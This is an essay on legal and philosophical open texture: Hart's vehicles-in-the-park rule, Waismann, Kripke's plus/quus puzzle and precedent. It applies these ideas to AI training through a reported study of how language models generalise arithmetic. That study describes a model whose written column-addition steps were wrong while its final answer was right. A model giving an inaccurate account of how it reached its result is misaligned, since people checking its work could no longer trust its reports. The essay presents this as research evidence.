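# Open texture and why a finite set of cases cannot settle new conflicts

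## What open texture is, and why both rules and examples run out

A rule or concept has open texture if a case could always arise that its past use does not settle, however clear it has been so far. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea in 1945 as a point about words. H. L. A. Hart, a legal philosopher at Oxford, applied it to law in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), and legal theorists still argue about what he meant by it. The problem is older than the name. People guide later decisions both by stating rules and by deciding cases that others are to follow, but eventually a situation arises that resembles several old cases with different outcomes. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who decides such a case is applying existing standards or making new ones.

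AI developers face the same difficulty, because they train and guide models with worked examples and written principles, and users then bring situations that neither settles. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this kind of interpretive ambiguity a central obstacle to aligning AI systems with rules in ordinary language, and argues that training methods lack the tools legal systems have for handling it.

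### Telling and showing

Hart begins with two fathers teaching their sons how to behave in church. One tells his son before they set out, "Every man and boy must take off his hat on entering a church." The other takes off his own hat at the door and tells his son to look, since this is the right way to behave. Hart uses them as a model of the two main ways a legal system communicates standards in advance. Legislation relies on general words, as the first father does, while precedent relies on examples, which are decided cases that people expect later decision-makers to respect.

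Demonstration seems a much weaker method than verbal instruction. The boy has watched a man take off his hat with one hand, at a certain speed, and put it under the seat. The gesture alone doesn't show whether the hand matters, or whether the hat may go back on once they have sat down. Children mostly manage, and Hart's explanation is that the boy relies on common sense, a feeling for the occasion, and some knowledge of what adults think important. A boy given the instruction seems to need less help, because the words specify only the features that count.

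The boy who was told the rule has less of an advantage than it seems over the boy who was only shown an example. He knows to take off a cap at the door of a cathedral, but he may not know whether the rule covers a bandage wound round his head, or a deconsecrated chapel that now houses a café. He then has to ask, as the other boy does, whether this is enough like the obvious case. Hart says that at such points the plain case becomes an authoritative example, and whoever applies the rule must judge whether the new situation resembles it sufficiently in the relevant respects. Words restrict which features deserve attention more closely and more permanently than a bare example does, so rules run out later than examples, but both eventually leave some cases unsettled.

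### No vehicles in the park

Hart's best-known example is a rule forbidding vehicles in a public park. He first used it in 1958 against American legal realists who he thought had spent so much time on difficult appeals that they underestimated how often legal rules give a plain answer. He almost certainly took the idea from *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), as Schauer argues in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008). That case concerned whether an airplane counted as a vehicle under a federal statute on moving stolen vehicles across state lines.

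Ordinary cars, buses and motorcycles are clearly vehicles, while bicycles and roller skates are doubtful. Hart then asks about an electric toy car. It has wheels and a motor, and a child can drive it, but it is slow and nearly silent. When the lawmakers wrote the rule, they decided that peace and quiet in the park was worth the exclusion of cars and buses. They never weighed that quiet against the enjoyment children get from such toys, so they left open whether some of it should give way. An official who encounters the toy car has to make that choice for them. In doing so, the official makes the rule's aim more definite and incidentally decides what "vehicle" means in it.

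When it is unclear whether a rule applies, lawyers can use canons of interpretation, which are general maxims for reading legal texts. Under one familiar canon, a general word at the end of a list covers only things of the same kind as the items before it. Suppose the rule had read "no cars, buses, motorcycles or other vehicles". The toy car is of the same kind if the kind is "things with motors", but not if it is "things that belong on roads". The phrase "of the same kind" is itself a general expression with doubtful cases, and a further canon for interpreting it would contain more such expressions. Hart therefore argues that canons reduce uncertainty but cannot remove it, because they are themselves general rules about the use of language.

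Even the obvious cases may depend on more than the meanings of words. Lon Fuller, Hart's opponent in the 1958 exchange, imagined a group of patriots who want to mount a military truck in working order on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but it is far from clear that the rule should exclude it. Schauer reads Fuller as largely accepting that there are doubtful cases at the edge, but denying that language alone could determine the clear ones at the centre. Whether or not Fuller was right about language, his example shows that the number of features two cases share cannot be what makes them alike, because the memorial shares nearly every physical feature with the trucks the rule was meant to exclude.

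### Where the term comes from

Hart took the term "open texture" from Waismann, who had a different purpose. Waismann had belonged to the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers between the wars whose central doctrine was that the meaning of a statement is the method of verifying it. In his 1945 paper "Verifiability", he attacked a crude form of that doctrine and the idea that one can translate statements about physical objects into statements about sense experience.

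One of Waismann's examples, quoted in *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019), concerns a cat. Someone says that there is a cat next door, goes to look, and sees one. He can pat it and make it purr. Suppose the creature later grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. The way people have used the word "cat" does not determine whether it is a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species, and more facts about the animal would not determine this either. Shapiro and Roberts define a predicate *P* as having open texture if there could be an object *a* such that neither the established use of *P* nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether *P* applies to *a*. Cats do not actually behave like this, but for Waismann it is enough that such things could happen. He makes this point about gold that passes every chemical test but emits a new sort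 of radiation.

Open texture is easily confused with ambiguity and vagueness, but it differs from both. An ambiguous word has more than one established meaning. A notice forbidding bats in the hall could refer to animals or sports equipment, and a reader can settle the matter by asking which is meant. A vague word, in Waismann's usage, is one whose actual use fluctuates, such as "heap" or "pink". A more exact rule can remove vagueness. Shapiro and Roberts, for example, stipulate that a man is tall if he measures at least 1.835 metres. No such stipulation can remove open texture, because nobody knows in advance where the doubt will arise. The word "mother", an example they take from Simon Blackburn's dictionary of philosophy, was not vague while the woman who produced the ovum was always the woman who carried the child. Once medicine made it possible for these to be different women, the old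 usage did not determine which of them was the real mother.

Waismann summed this up by calling open texture something like the possibility of vagueness. Ben-Yami objects to this formula in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, partly because it treats vagueness as a fluctuating use of a word, which he finds problematic. Waismann also did not think that every concept is open. Ogleznev (2022) explains in *Friedrich Waismann’s Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts* that mathematical concepts are closed, since an inductive definition, for example, completely fixes what a natural number is.

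Many later philosophers would also exempt names of natural kinds. On their view, "gold" refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of gold, and scientists will eventually find out whether the odd radioactive sample has it. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on the metaphysics, but note that people classify things for many purposes besides scientific ones. A cook groups tomatoes with lettuce, while a biologist groups them with oranges. Even if the exemption holds for gold, it does little to help a park authority decide what to do with the toy car, because no future discovery about the inner nature of vehicles will settle that question.

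### What Hart changed

Hart's doubtful cases are much easier to foresee than Waismann's. No lawmaker could be blamed for failing to anticipate a cat that rises from the dead, but anyone who thought briefly about parks would have come up with roller skates. Bix (1991), in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, begins a larger reinterpretation with this contrast. He allows that the two ideas come close in the extreme case, since a draughtsman who spent many hours listing everything on wheels that might enter a park would miss only surprises closer to Waismann's. But the two men were working on different problems. Waismann was writing about language in general, where some looseness does no harm. If a friend points at a toy car and says "that vehicle", we find the usage quaint but know what she means. A rule has to guide conduct on an indefinite number of occasions, so its exact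 scope matters in a way that a passing remark's does not.

Bix concludes from this that Hart, contrary to the usual reading, never proved from language that judges must have discretion, but gave reasons for applying rules in a way that leaves them some. Hart does at times write as though the nature of language forced discretion on judges, but he also describes a way of avoiding it, which he calls formalism. Under formalism, judges treat certain features of the plain case as necessary and sufficient, and apply the rule to whatever has them, regardless of the consequences. Hart rejects this for a policy reason, which is that its results are bad. Thornton (2023), in *Closing In on Open Texture*, agrees that Hart and Waismann were describing different things and partly blames the translation. Waismann's German phrase was *Porosität der Begriffe*, the porosity of concepts. The English version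 dropped the word "concepts", so lawyers could speak of the open texture of law without asking whether they were still talking about the words in it.

Bix seems right about the structure of Hart's argument, so someone who values certainty enough could accept everything Waismann says about cats and still prefer frozen rules. Hart has the non-semantic reason he needs to answer such a person.

### Why a longer list does not help

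Hart writes that people who make rules have two connected handicaps, relative ignorance of fact and relative indeterminacy of aim. He concedes that neither would trouble them if things had only a finite number of features and lawmakers knew all the features and all the ways they could combine. Lawmakers could then provide for every possibility in advance, and judges would have no choices left to make. Such a code would be possible but long, since thirty yes-or-no features give more than a billion combinations.

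Imagining more cases and writing them down can reduce ignorance of fact, but it leaves indeterminacy of aim in the cases nobody has considered. Suppose the park authority adds two hundred entries to its rule. Prams may come in, motorcycles may not, and tricycles may come in if the rider is under eight. Each entry records a trade-off that someone has considered. The entry on tricycles shows how the authority ranked quiet against play for tricycles. If nobody thought about ambulances, it does not show how the authority ranks quiet against the life of a jogger who has collapsed by the lake. The authority may not yet have formed a preference on that point, in which case better drafting could not bring one out. Longer lists do reduce doubt, and a sensible authority will write them, but each new entry settles the aim only for the cases it covers.

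A formalist could reply that we should close the list anyway and use a fixed definition to cover the remaining cases. If a vehicle is defined as anything with wheels and a motor that carries a person, officials never have to weigh anything again, but the rule bans the ambulance, the toy car and a disabled visitor's powered wheelchair. Hart objects that this settles questions using features that someone chose before knowing what would depend on them. We then have to ban things that any reasonable version of our aim would allow.

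Rules made in advance hold up when one consideration nearly always dominates, but they run out sooner when several compete and their weights vary with the circumstances. Killing is so grave that very few circumstances change our view of it, so a flat prohibition with a short list of exceptions, such as self-defence, works well. Precautions against injuring others are harder to fix in advance. Stopping, looking and listening before driving across a junction is a sensible precaution with almost no downside, except when a man is bleeding to death in the back of the car. The law of negligence therefore requires "reasonable" care and leaves courts to balance safety against other interests case by case.

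The claim about aims also has a weak spot, which Bix identifies. Hart writes throughout of what "we" had in mind and what "we" must now decide, as if the same people made the rule and applied it. Usually they are different people. A judge applying a legislature's statute could look through the records, or ask what the lawmakers would have said about skateboards if someone had raised the matter, and Hart considers neither step. Such inquiries would sometimes produce an answer, so aims are probably less indeterminate than Hart suggests, though it is hard to believe they would always produce one. The ambulance is an easy case, but the lawmakers might well have split over the toy car.

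### Deciding by precedent

Everything so far applies more strongly when the guidance consists of decided cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* separates following a precedent, where the later case is the same as the earlier one, from arguing by analogy, where it is only similar. It lists what "same" and "similar" mean as open problems. A precedent is an authority for a rule called its *ratio decidendi*, literally the reason for deciding. A later court distinguishes a precedent when it declines to follow it because the new case differs in a relevant way.

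In an invented example, a court fines a man for riding a petrol scooter along a park path on a Sunday. The ratio could be "no motor transport on the paths", "nothing faster than a walker where people are walking" or "no engine noise at weekends", since each would justify the fine. Another court later acquits a gardener who drove an electric cart down the same path on a Tuesday to clear fallen branches. Judges who favour the ban on motors can keep it if they distinguish the gardener's case and add an exception for park maintenance, while judges who prefer the rule about noise need no exception.

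Hart acknowledges that English law has no single method for finding the ratio of a case and no uniquely correct way of wording it, though in the great majority of cases lawyers have little doubt what it is. Arthur Goodhart made the best-known attempt at a method, which is to look for the facts that the first judge treated as material. Lücke, who defends a version of it in the *Bond Law Review*, finds both of its key words ambiguous. "Facts" might mean the particular facts of the precedent, from which one argues by analogy, or classes of fact, from which one deduces. "Material" might mean important for justifying the decision or important for laying down what others must do. So the method itself needs interpreting, much as the canons did.

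Courts bound by a precedent can also reshape it. They narrow its rule when they distinguish a new case from it, and Hart thinks no one could list all the differences that might justify doing so. They widen the rule when they follow the precedent but drop a restriction they now think unnecessary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, a later court may not narrow the rule in a way that implies the earlier case was wrongly decided. In the park example, that forbids any new rule under which the scooter rider would have gone free, but it still permits many others.

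Now a woman who cannot walk far arrives on a Sunday afternoon in an electric mobility scooter. She resembles the man who paid the fine because she has a motor and the path is crowded, but she is silent, like the gardener. Having a better reason than amusement for using a motor may also connect her with the gardener. This is a novel conflict, meaning a new case that resembles several precedents with different outcomes, none of which settles it. The court has discretion, which is room to choose among outcomes that the governing standards leave open. Standards can still constrain that choice, and discretion is unconstrained only when no standard bears on the choice at all.

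### The argument in premises

The reasoning behind these examples applies to any case set, meaning any finite collection of decided cases that someone uses as guidance.

1. Every case set is finite.
2. Any new situation differs from each decided case, and also resembles it, in indefinitely many respects.
3. Whether the new situation is similar enough to a decided case to deserve the same outcome depends on which respects matter, and how much.
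4. The decided cases, taken as a list of facts and outcomes, do not determine which respects matter.
5. So a situation can always arise that the case set alone does not settle, and whoever decides it must draw on something besides the cases.

Every case set is obviously finite. The best support for the claim about indefinitely many respects is Waismann's remark, quoted by Bix, that "Any real thing is inexhaustible." Someone can always add to a description of a chair or a Sunday afternoon, and the addition may turn out to matter. Fuller's truck supports the third premise because it matches the excluded trucks in almost every respect except those that bear on the rule's purpose.

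The fourth premise is the most open to challenge. Precedents rarely reach later courts as bare facts and outcomes, because judges write reasons that state which facts counted. A set of cases with reasons is much more informative than one without. Someone who read the scooter judgment and found a page on the danger to walkers could not reasonably claim not to know why the man paid. But reasons are written in general words, so they have plain and doubtful applications like any rule. "Danger to walkers" covers the petrol scooter, but it doesn't settle whether a mobility scooter at four miles an hour is covered, which is the question the court was trying to answer.

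This conclusion is compatible with most situations being settled, and the "something besides the cases" may constrain the answer tightly. A shared sense of purpose, the habits of people with the same training, or a moral principle that best explains the earlier decisions might determine which respects are relevant. Hart holds that the problem arises only at the margins and that even there the choice need not be arbitrary. A sceptic will ask why it arises only there, since past uses of even an ordinary word like "plus" are also finite and fit more than one way of continuing to use it.

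## The sceptic's view: past cases fit any continuation

For any finite list of decided cases and any desired outcome in a new case, there is a rule that fits both. One can always build it by listing the old cases with their outcomes and adding the new case with the desired outcome. If the courts decided both park cases in spring, a rule that forbids motors on Sundays until the end of May and permits everything from June onwards agrees with both decisions. Under that rule, a man who rides a petrol scooter there after May goes free. The sceptic asks what makes this rule a trick, as most people would call it, when it fits the record as well as any rule a sensible judge would propose.

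The most powerful version of this scepticism comes from outside law. It concerns arithmetic, where rules seem to leave the least room for doubt.

### The pupil who writes 1004

In Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), a teacher trains a pupil to write series of numbers at orders such as "+1" and "+2", and tests him on numbers up to 1000. When the teacher asks him to continue the "+2" series beyond 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher protests, but the pupil says that he went on in the same way and thought this was what he was meant to do.

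Repeating the old examples would not help, because the pupil accepts all of them. Wittgenstein suggests that the pupil naturally takes the order as we would take an order to add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000 and 6 up to 3000. He compares the pupil to someone who reacts to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip to the wrist.

The teacher could insist that she meant him to write 1002 all along. But she never had that step in mind, or the step from 1866 to 1868, or any of infinitely many others. She might reply that she meant something general, that he should always write the next number but one, and that every step follows from this. But Wittgenstein is asking what follows from that sentence at any given step. He later states the difficulty as a paradox: no rule could determine a course of action, because we can interpret the rule to fit any course of action.

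### Plus and quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke turned these remarks into a sustained argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He said he was presenting Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him, and many readers doubt that Wittgenstein would have accepted it.

Suppose that a woman has only ever added numbers below 57, and now meets the sum 68 + 57. She works it out and answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have answered 5. He agrees that 125 is the sum of the two numbers, but has a suggestion about what she used to mean by "plus" and "+". Perhaps she meant a different function, which Kripke calls quaddition, or "quus" for short:

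x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum she has done so far has the same answer under plus and quus, so her record fits both equally well. If she meant quus, she has to answer 5 to keep using the word as she always has. She will naturally say that she is applying the same function as before. Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, quotes Kripke as asking in response which function that was, given that she had only a finite number of examples of it.

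The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* distinguishes two ways 125 can be correct. It is arithmetically correct because it is the sum of 68 and 57, which nobody disputes. It is correct as an answer to her question only if "+", as she uses it, stands for addition. Kripke admits that the quus hypothesis is wild and no doubt false. But if it is false, some fact about her must make it false, and the sceptic challenges her to produce that fact. It must make it true that she meant plus and not quus, and it must also show why she is justified in answering 125.

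The sceptic lets her assume a perfect memory and complete access to everything she has ever done or thought. If she cannot find the fact even then, he concludes that it does not exist. This differs from the familiar worry that we can never be certain of anything. The same argument then applies to what she means today, and to every other word, which leads to the conclusion that nobody ever means anything. Kripke called that conclusion "insane and intolerable", and spent the rest of the book looking for a way to live with the argument.

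### Looking for the fact

She might say that she never relied on examples, because she learned a procedure of writing the numbers in columns, adding the columns from right to left, and carrying. The sceptic will ask whether by "carry" she meant carrying in sums of numbers below 57 and doing something else in larger ones. She could state a further rule for applying the word "carry", but the sceptic could doubt the meaning of its words in the same way. As Wittgenstein put it, "any interpretation still hangs in the air along with what it interprets". Hart's point about canons of interpretation has the same structure, though he applied it only to doubtful cases.

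A more promising answer appeals to her dispositions, meaning what she would say if asked. She had never added 68 and 57 before today, but she would have answered 125. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out three difficulties with this answer. One is that her dispositions are also finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before taking them in, so the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from plus only for those numbers. Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions extend further than we could ever test them. For example, a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before it got there. Paul Boghossian objected that the glass would still be an ordinary glass there, whereas a person who could add such numbers might need a brain the size of the universe. With that brain she would also beat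 Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody concludes from this that she has the potential to be world champion.

People also make systematic mistakes. A man who always forgets to carry will say that 19 and 19 make 28. If his dispositions fix what he means, his answer is correct for some function other than addition, but we want to say that he means addition and has made a mistake. In 2020 Jared Warren proposed counting only what people reliably do in normal conditions, when they are clear-headed and nothing interferes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a clear-headed person who answers 125 might still mean quus and be making a mistake. A description of normal conditions would have to rule out such mistakes for infinitely many quus-like functions, and it is hard to see how it could without mentioning what the person means.

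Kripke's main objection is that dispositions concern what she will answer, while the meaning of "plus" is supposed to settle what she should answer. Philosophers still argue about whether meaning is normative in this way. The objection is harder to reject for decided cases, because even a perfect prediction of how a judge will rule on the mobility scooter would not help that judge decide how to rule.

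Quus also looks contrived, and David Lewis thought this solved the problem. On his view, addition is the more natural thing to mean because adding, unlike "quadding", goes on in the same way when the numbers get big. Boghossian doubts that any single notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Kripke and Crispin Wright object to appeals to simplicity because someone who knows that 125 fits what she meant does not find this out by comparing hypotheses about her own past behaviour and choosing the simplest.

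That last objection is weaker for courts. A judge reading old decisions is looking for the hypothesis that best explains them, and can reject the rule that expires in May because nothing in either case suggests that the date mattered. But simplicity still leaves rules that people would actually argue about. "No engine noise" and "no motors on Sundays" are both simple, and both fit the two decisions, since the man the court fined was noisy and rode on a Sunday, while the gardener was quiet and drove on a Tuesday. The woman on the electric mobility scooter is quiet and comes on a Sunday, so she may enter under the first rule but not the second.

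### Agreement with other people

In his own answer, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, Kripke gives up the search for a fact about the individual and relies instead on the practice of a community. We can say that someone means addition by "plus" if her answers agree with ours often enough, especially on easy sums, and her mistakes resemble ours. This way of talking is useful because a shopper who wants five apples needs to know which grocers count as she does.

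The sceptic can reply that a community's past sums are still finite, so the whole community might have meant quus. Wright (1984) holds that, as far as objective meaning is concerned, the community ultimately fares no better than a person who tries to speak a language alone. McCullagh (2002), in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Practices*, argues similarly that if rules lead to a regress because each needs another to fix its application, then practices do too, so practices cannot be the more basic notion in an explanation. Boghossian adds that "credit people with addition when they agree with us" is itself a norm, so someone who denies that there are facts about what complies with a norm is not entitled to rely on it.

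I think these objections defeat communal practice as an account of what makes 125 correct. They don't undermine its description of how people catch errors: they notice when someone has applied the rule differently and tell them.

Wittgenstein himself thought the paradox rested on a misunderstanding, because in the argument we keep giving one interpretation after another, as if each satisfied us until we thought of the next. He concluded that "there is a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation". For example, a walker who comes to a signpost usually turns the way it points without choosing a reading of it, because she has grown up among people who use signposts regularly. If pressed for reasons, she soon runs out and can only say that this is what she does.

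John McDowell argues that Kripke accepted the paradox when he should have rejected the assumption behind it, that whatever is in a person's mind needs an interpretation before anything can accord or conflict with it. Without this assumption, the regress never starts. Kripke had considered treating meaning addition by "plus" as a basic state that nothing else explains, but he called this desperate because it leaves the state mysterious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise notes that one can still ask what makes standards of correctness possible. McDowell seems right about the regress, since the sceptic gives no good reason to think that every application requires an interpretation. But observing that trained people simply go on does not explain what makes them right to go on as they do.

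### Easy cases and hard cases

The puzzle about plus and the problem of open texture both start from a finite record, but they affect different cases. Kripke's puzzle applies to every use of every word, including 2 + 2 and the bus that drives into the park. The sceptic could suggest that "vehicle" always meant "vehicle, until this afternoon", and nothing in the record would refute him. Open texture affects only cases that shared practice does not settle. Wittgenstein remarks that mathematicians do not come to blows over whether someone has obeyed a rule, and park officials similarly agree about buses. But they may well disagree about the mobility scooter without either side having misunderstood its training.

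Even a complete solution to Kripke's puzzle would leave the hard case open. Dispositions, simplicity or communal practice might fix what the rule means, but the officials' dispositions are divided, two simple rules still fit the past cases, and the community has no practice yet for mobility scooters. Officials can see at once that the bus must stay out, without interpreting the rule, but they have to interpret it when the woman arrives.

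For the same reason, the puzzle doesn't support a judge who claims she may decide hard cases as she likes. If it did, it would also let her release at will the next man who rides a petrol scooter through a Sunday crowd, and hardly anyone thinks she may do that. The puzzle applies equally to both cases, so it can't explain why one is hard and the other easy. Legal theorists who doubt that rules bind judges need a different argument, and Hart's answer to them begins with the cases nobody disputes.

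The puzzle still matters for hard cases because it shows that the record does not settle even the easy ones by itself. People settle those easily because they share training and reactions that the record does not contain. Wittgenstein says that communication requires agreement in judgments as well as in definitions. Where that agreement is missing, a judge who rereads the old cases more carefully may find nothing further in them. A decision-maker who never had the training could also go wrong where nobody expected any difficulty, as the pupil did at 1000.

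### Many functions, the same examples

Machine learning has an exact counterpart of the sceptic's claim. Suppose a program receives three examples, in which 1 goes to 2, 2 goes to 4 and 3 goes to 6. The function f(x) = 2x fits them. So does

g(x) = 2x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

for any number c, because the added term is zero at 1, 2 and 3. For x = 4 the first function gives 8 and the second gives 8 + 6c, so a suitable choice of c will produce any answer at all. A fourth example would exclude most of these functions, but multiplying the added term by (x − 4) brings in a new family that fits all four. Since the examples never narrow the choice to one function, something else about the learner has to. Engineers call this its inductive bias. It may come from the design of the model, from the way it represents its inputs, or from the training procedure.

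Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply Kripke's argument to large language models. They treat the training text as a finite history of use. A model that does well on it may have acquired addition or something like quus, and a test on unfamiliar data cannot settle which, because the test is one more finite set of examples. They do not think it helps that training gives a model a disposition to respond to new inputs, since the sceptic will ask whether it is a plus disposition or a quus disposition. They also consider "learning in the limit", in which a learner revises its hypothesis as the data grow, but this assumes that the words keep their meaning throughout, which the sceptic disputes.

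For their addition experiment, they trained six fairly small models on sums with a limited number of digits, then tested them on longer ones. They repeated the training with extra mechanisms for representing numbers. They counted a sum as correct only if every digit was right.

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Accuracy at trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer, with number machinery |
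|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | 30.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| OPT-125M | 6 digits | 36.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.4% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% | 8.2% |

GPT-2 and OPT had barely learned the short sums without the extra machinery, so their failure on long ones was to be expected. The failure is more striking in Llama and Lucie, which were nearly perfect until the numbers grew by a digit or two. In the most informative run, Barman and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B position markers that show which digits line up in a column, but no instructions for adding or carrying. Its accuracy on the longest sums rose from zero to 34.2%. The training range was the same and only the model's tendencies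 had changed, so it extended what it had learned in a different way.

They then tested ten models for abstraction, which they define as replacing particular values with variables to form a general function. They used three Llama models, four Qwen models, two SmolLM2 models and OLMo-2-32B, ranging from 135 million to 70 billion parameters. In one of the 214 pairs of word problems, Janet produces 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each. The model had to write the formula (a − b − c)d and then use its own formula to calculate the income of a laboratory that sells ceramic blanks. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B scored 91.6% and 90.2% when they solved the second problem directly, but 86.9% and 72.0% when they had to use their formula.

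Scores fell sharply when the problems used numbers of up to thirteen digits. Qwen3-32B dropped to 43.5%, and Llama-3.1-70B dropped from 59.3% to 2.3%, although Llama found the right formula for more than 85% of the original problems. On a simpler set of 190 addition and subtraction problems, Qwen3-8B gave the right number 90.0% of the time and the right formula 64.7% of the time. Not every model showed this gap, since some smaller ones did better on the formulas after seeing five worked examples.

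A separate test gave models the rule for adding two numbers column by column and asked them to write out every step, but stating the rule in the prompt did not ensure that Qwen3-32B used it. On five-digit sums, the model gave the right total in 90 cases out of 100 but followed the rule correctly in only 24 of those. For 55900 + 40560, it wrote 0 for every column, reached a final line that implied a total of 100000, and then gave the correct answer, 96460. At 35 digits, it was right 39% of the time.

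None of this tests Kripke's claim directly. A model could score perfectly and still have learned a function that departs from addition later on, or score poorly and resemble the man who means addition but forgets to carry. Some of the failures also look like trouble with long arithmetic. When Barman and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the values for the thirteen-digit problems and asked for the answer directly, it scored 45.3%, hardly better than when it used its own formula. The experiments do give good evidence for the narrower conclusion that a correct answer is a poor guide to which procedure produced it. They included none of the strongest current systems, and the Qwen models ran with their reasoning mode switched off, so the collapse on longer sums has been shown only for the six models in the table. Barman and colleagues allow that tool use or training on intermediate steps might extend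 the range further.

Their most useful remark for case sets contrasts Kripke's communal answer with the testing of models. When a speaker says that 68 and 57 make 5, other people correct her, and this continuing practice holds her to the rule. A model under test is checked only against a benchmark, which they call "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases". Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, sharpens the contrast by arguing that only the people who receive a model's output enforce correctness, however capable the model is. That may not hold for every possible arrangement, and Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems a different standing. But the contrast is not specific to machines. A court's list of precedents would be just as frozen if nobody could appeal, dissent, or ask a later court to distinguish them.

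## Hart's view: a settled core and a bounded choice beyond it

The sceptics Hart had in mind were American legal realists, who had noticed that judges can read the same rule in several ways and often cite it only after making up their minds. Some of them concluded that talk of rules is a myth, and that law consists of courts' decisions and predictions of those decisions. Hart calls this claim rule-scepticism. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* he treats it as one of two great exaggerations, the other being formalism, and Bix places Hart's own position halfway between them. Hart answers the sceptics in stages, because narrower versions of their claim are harder to refute.

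### Courts need rules

Scepticism about all rules is self-defeating, because anyone who says that law is whatever courts decide has already accepted the rules that create courts. Suppose a magistrate and a passer-by both announce that the man on the petrol scooter owes fifty pounds. Only the magistrate's announcement is a court's decision, because a rule gives whoever holds her office the power to decide such cases. People who had no notion of a rule could not tell the two announcements apart. Sceptics also tended to say that statutes are only "sources" of law until a court applies them, which assumes further rules that empower a legislature to enact statutes.

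A more careful sceptic can accept this and limit the claim to rules that impose duties on ordinary people, such as the ban on vehicles. Hart replies that people plainly use such rules as standards. A walker who sees a motorcycle in the park may predict a fine, but he also complains that the rider shouldn't be there, and the rider may admit it. Hart calls this attitude the internal point of view. He agrees that a guarded prediction is often the best a lawyer can offer in an unsettled case. But a judge who states the law is not predicting her own ruling, and other people's predictions are reliable largely because judges treat rules as standards. Similarly, we can predict that a chess player will move a bishop diagonally because chess players accept that rule.

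Hart takes seriously a version of scepticism that concedes that citizens treat rules as standards but denies that courts do. On this view, judges may decide consistently enough for other people to plan around their decisions, and may even feel compelled to decide as they do. But they recognise no standard of correct judging, so open texture would extend to everything a court does.

### Exceptions and hunches

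Karl Llewellyn, a leading legal realist, wrote that rules matter so far as they help us predict what judges will do, and are otherwise "pretty playthings". One argument for this kind of scepticism about rules starts from the fact that nobody can list all the exceptions to a legal rule in advance. Hart calls someone who argues this way a disappointed absolutist, who assumes that a real rule would settle every case beforehand, discovers that legal rules don't, and decides that there are no rules.

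Hart's counterexample is a promise to visit a friend the next day. When the day comes, keeping the promise would mean neglecting someone who is dangerously ill. Most people would accept that as a good enough reason to break it, and nobody could list every other such reason. But Hart writes that "a rule that ends with the word 'unless …' is still a rule", so people aren't free to decide each time whether to keep their promises.

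This works only if people broadly agree on what may come after "unless". A man who missed the visit because he was enjoying a novel could not claim an exception, and if he could, the promise would not have bound him. So a rule can bind without a complete list of exceptions, as long as some excuses plainly fail. Judges therefore need a shared sense of which excuses fail, much as friends do with promises.

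Sceptics also point out that judges often reach a result by a hunch and look for the rule afterwards. Hart replies that people often follow rules without thinking of them, as when a driver stops at a red light or an experienced chess player moves a knight. The player is following a rule because she would cite it if challenged and would object if her opponent broke it. A baby who happens to push the knight to a permitted square would do neither. Whether a judge followed a precedent likewise depends much more on how she justifies her ruling and criticises other people's than on what first went through her mind.

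Hart admits that a judge might decide by hunch, then pick a rule from a catalogue and pretend to have followed it, and that our tests for such pretence are fallible. He thinks it evident that most decisions are either honest attempts to apply a rule or hunches that the judge can defend by a rule she already accepted. He gives no evidence of how common pretence is, and a sceptic could reasonably ask for some.

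### Scorer's discretion

Hart is most interested in the argument from finality. When a supreme court has ruled, calling its decision wrong changes nobody's rights. A legislature can reverse the ruling's effect with a new statute, but the same court will interpret that statute. Bishop Hoadly, whom the American jurist John Chipman Gray liked to quote, concluded that whoever has absolute authority to interpret the laws is the real lawgiver.

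Hart answers with the example of cricket. Players can keep score themselves, and a player who says his side has made a run is applying the scoring rule as honestly as he can. Suppose the players then appoint a scorer whose rulings are final. This settles disputes quickly, but a careless or drunk scorer may record a run when the batsman never moved, and that run counts. A player who protests is right about what happened, but his protest doesn't change the result.

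The scorer's ruling now settles the score, but the scoring rule is the same as before, and he has a duty to apply it as well as he can. Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", where the only rule for scoring is that the scorer decides. In that game no ruling could be mistaken, and a player who announced the score could only be guessing what the scorer would say. In cricket the player and the scorer apply the same rule, so the scorer can be wrong even though his ruling is final.

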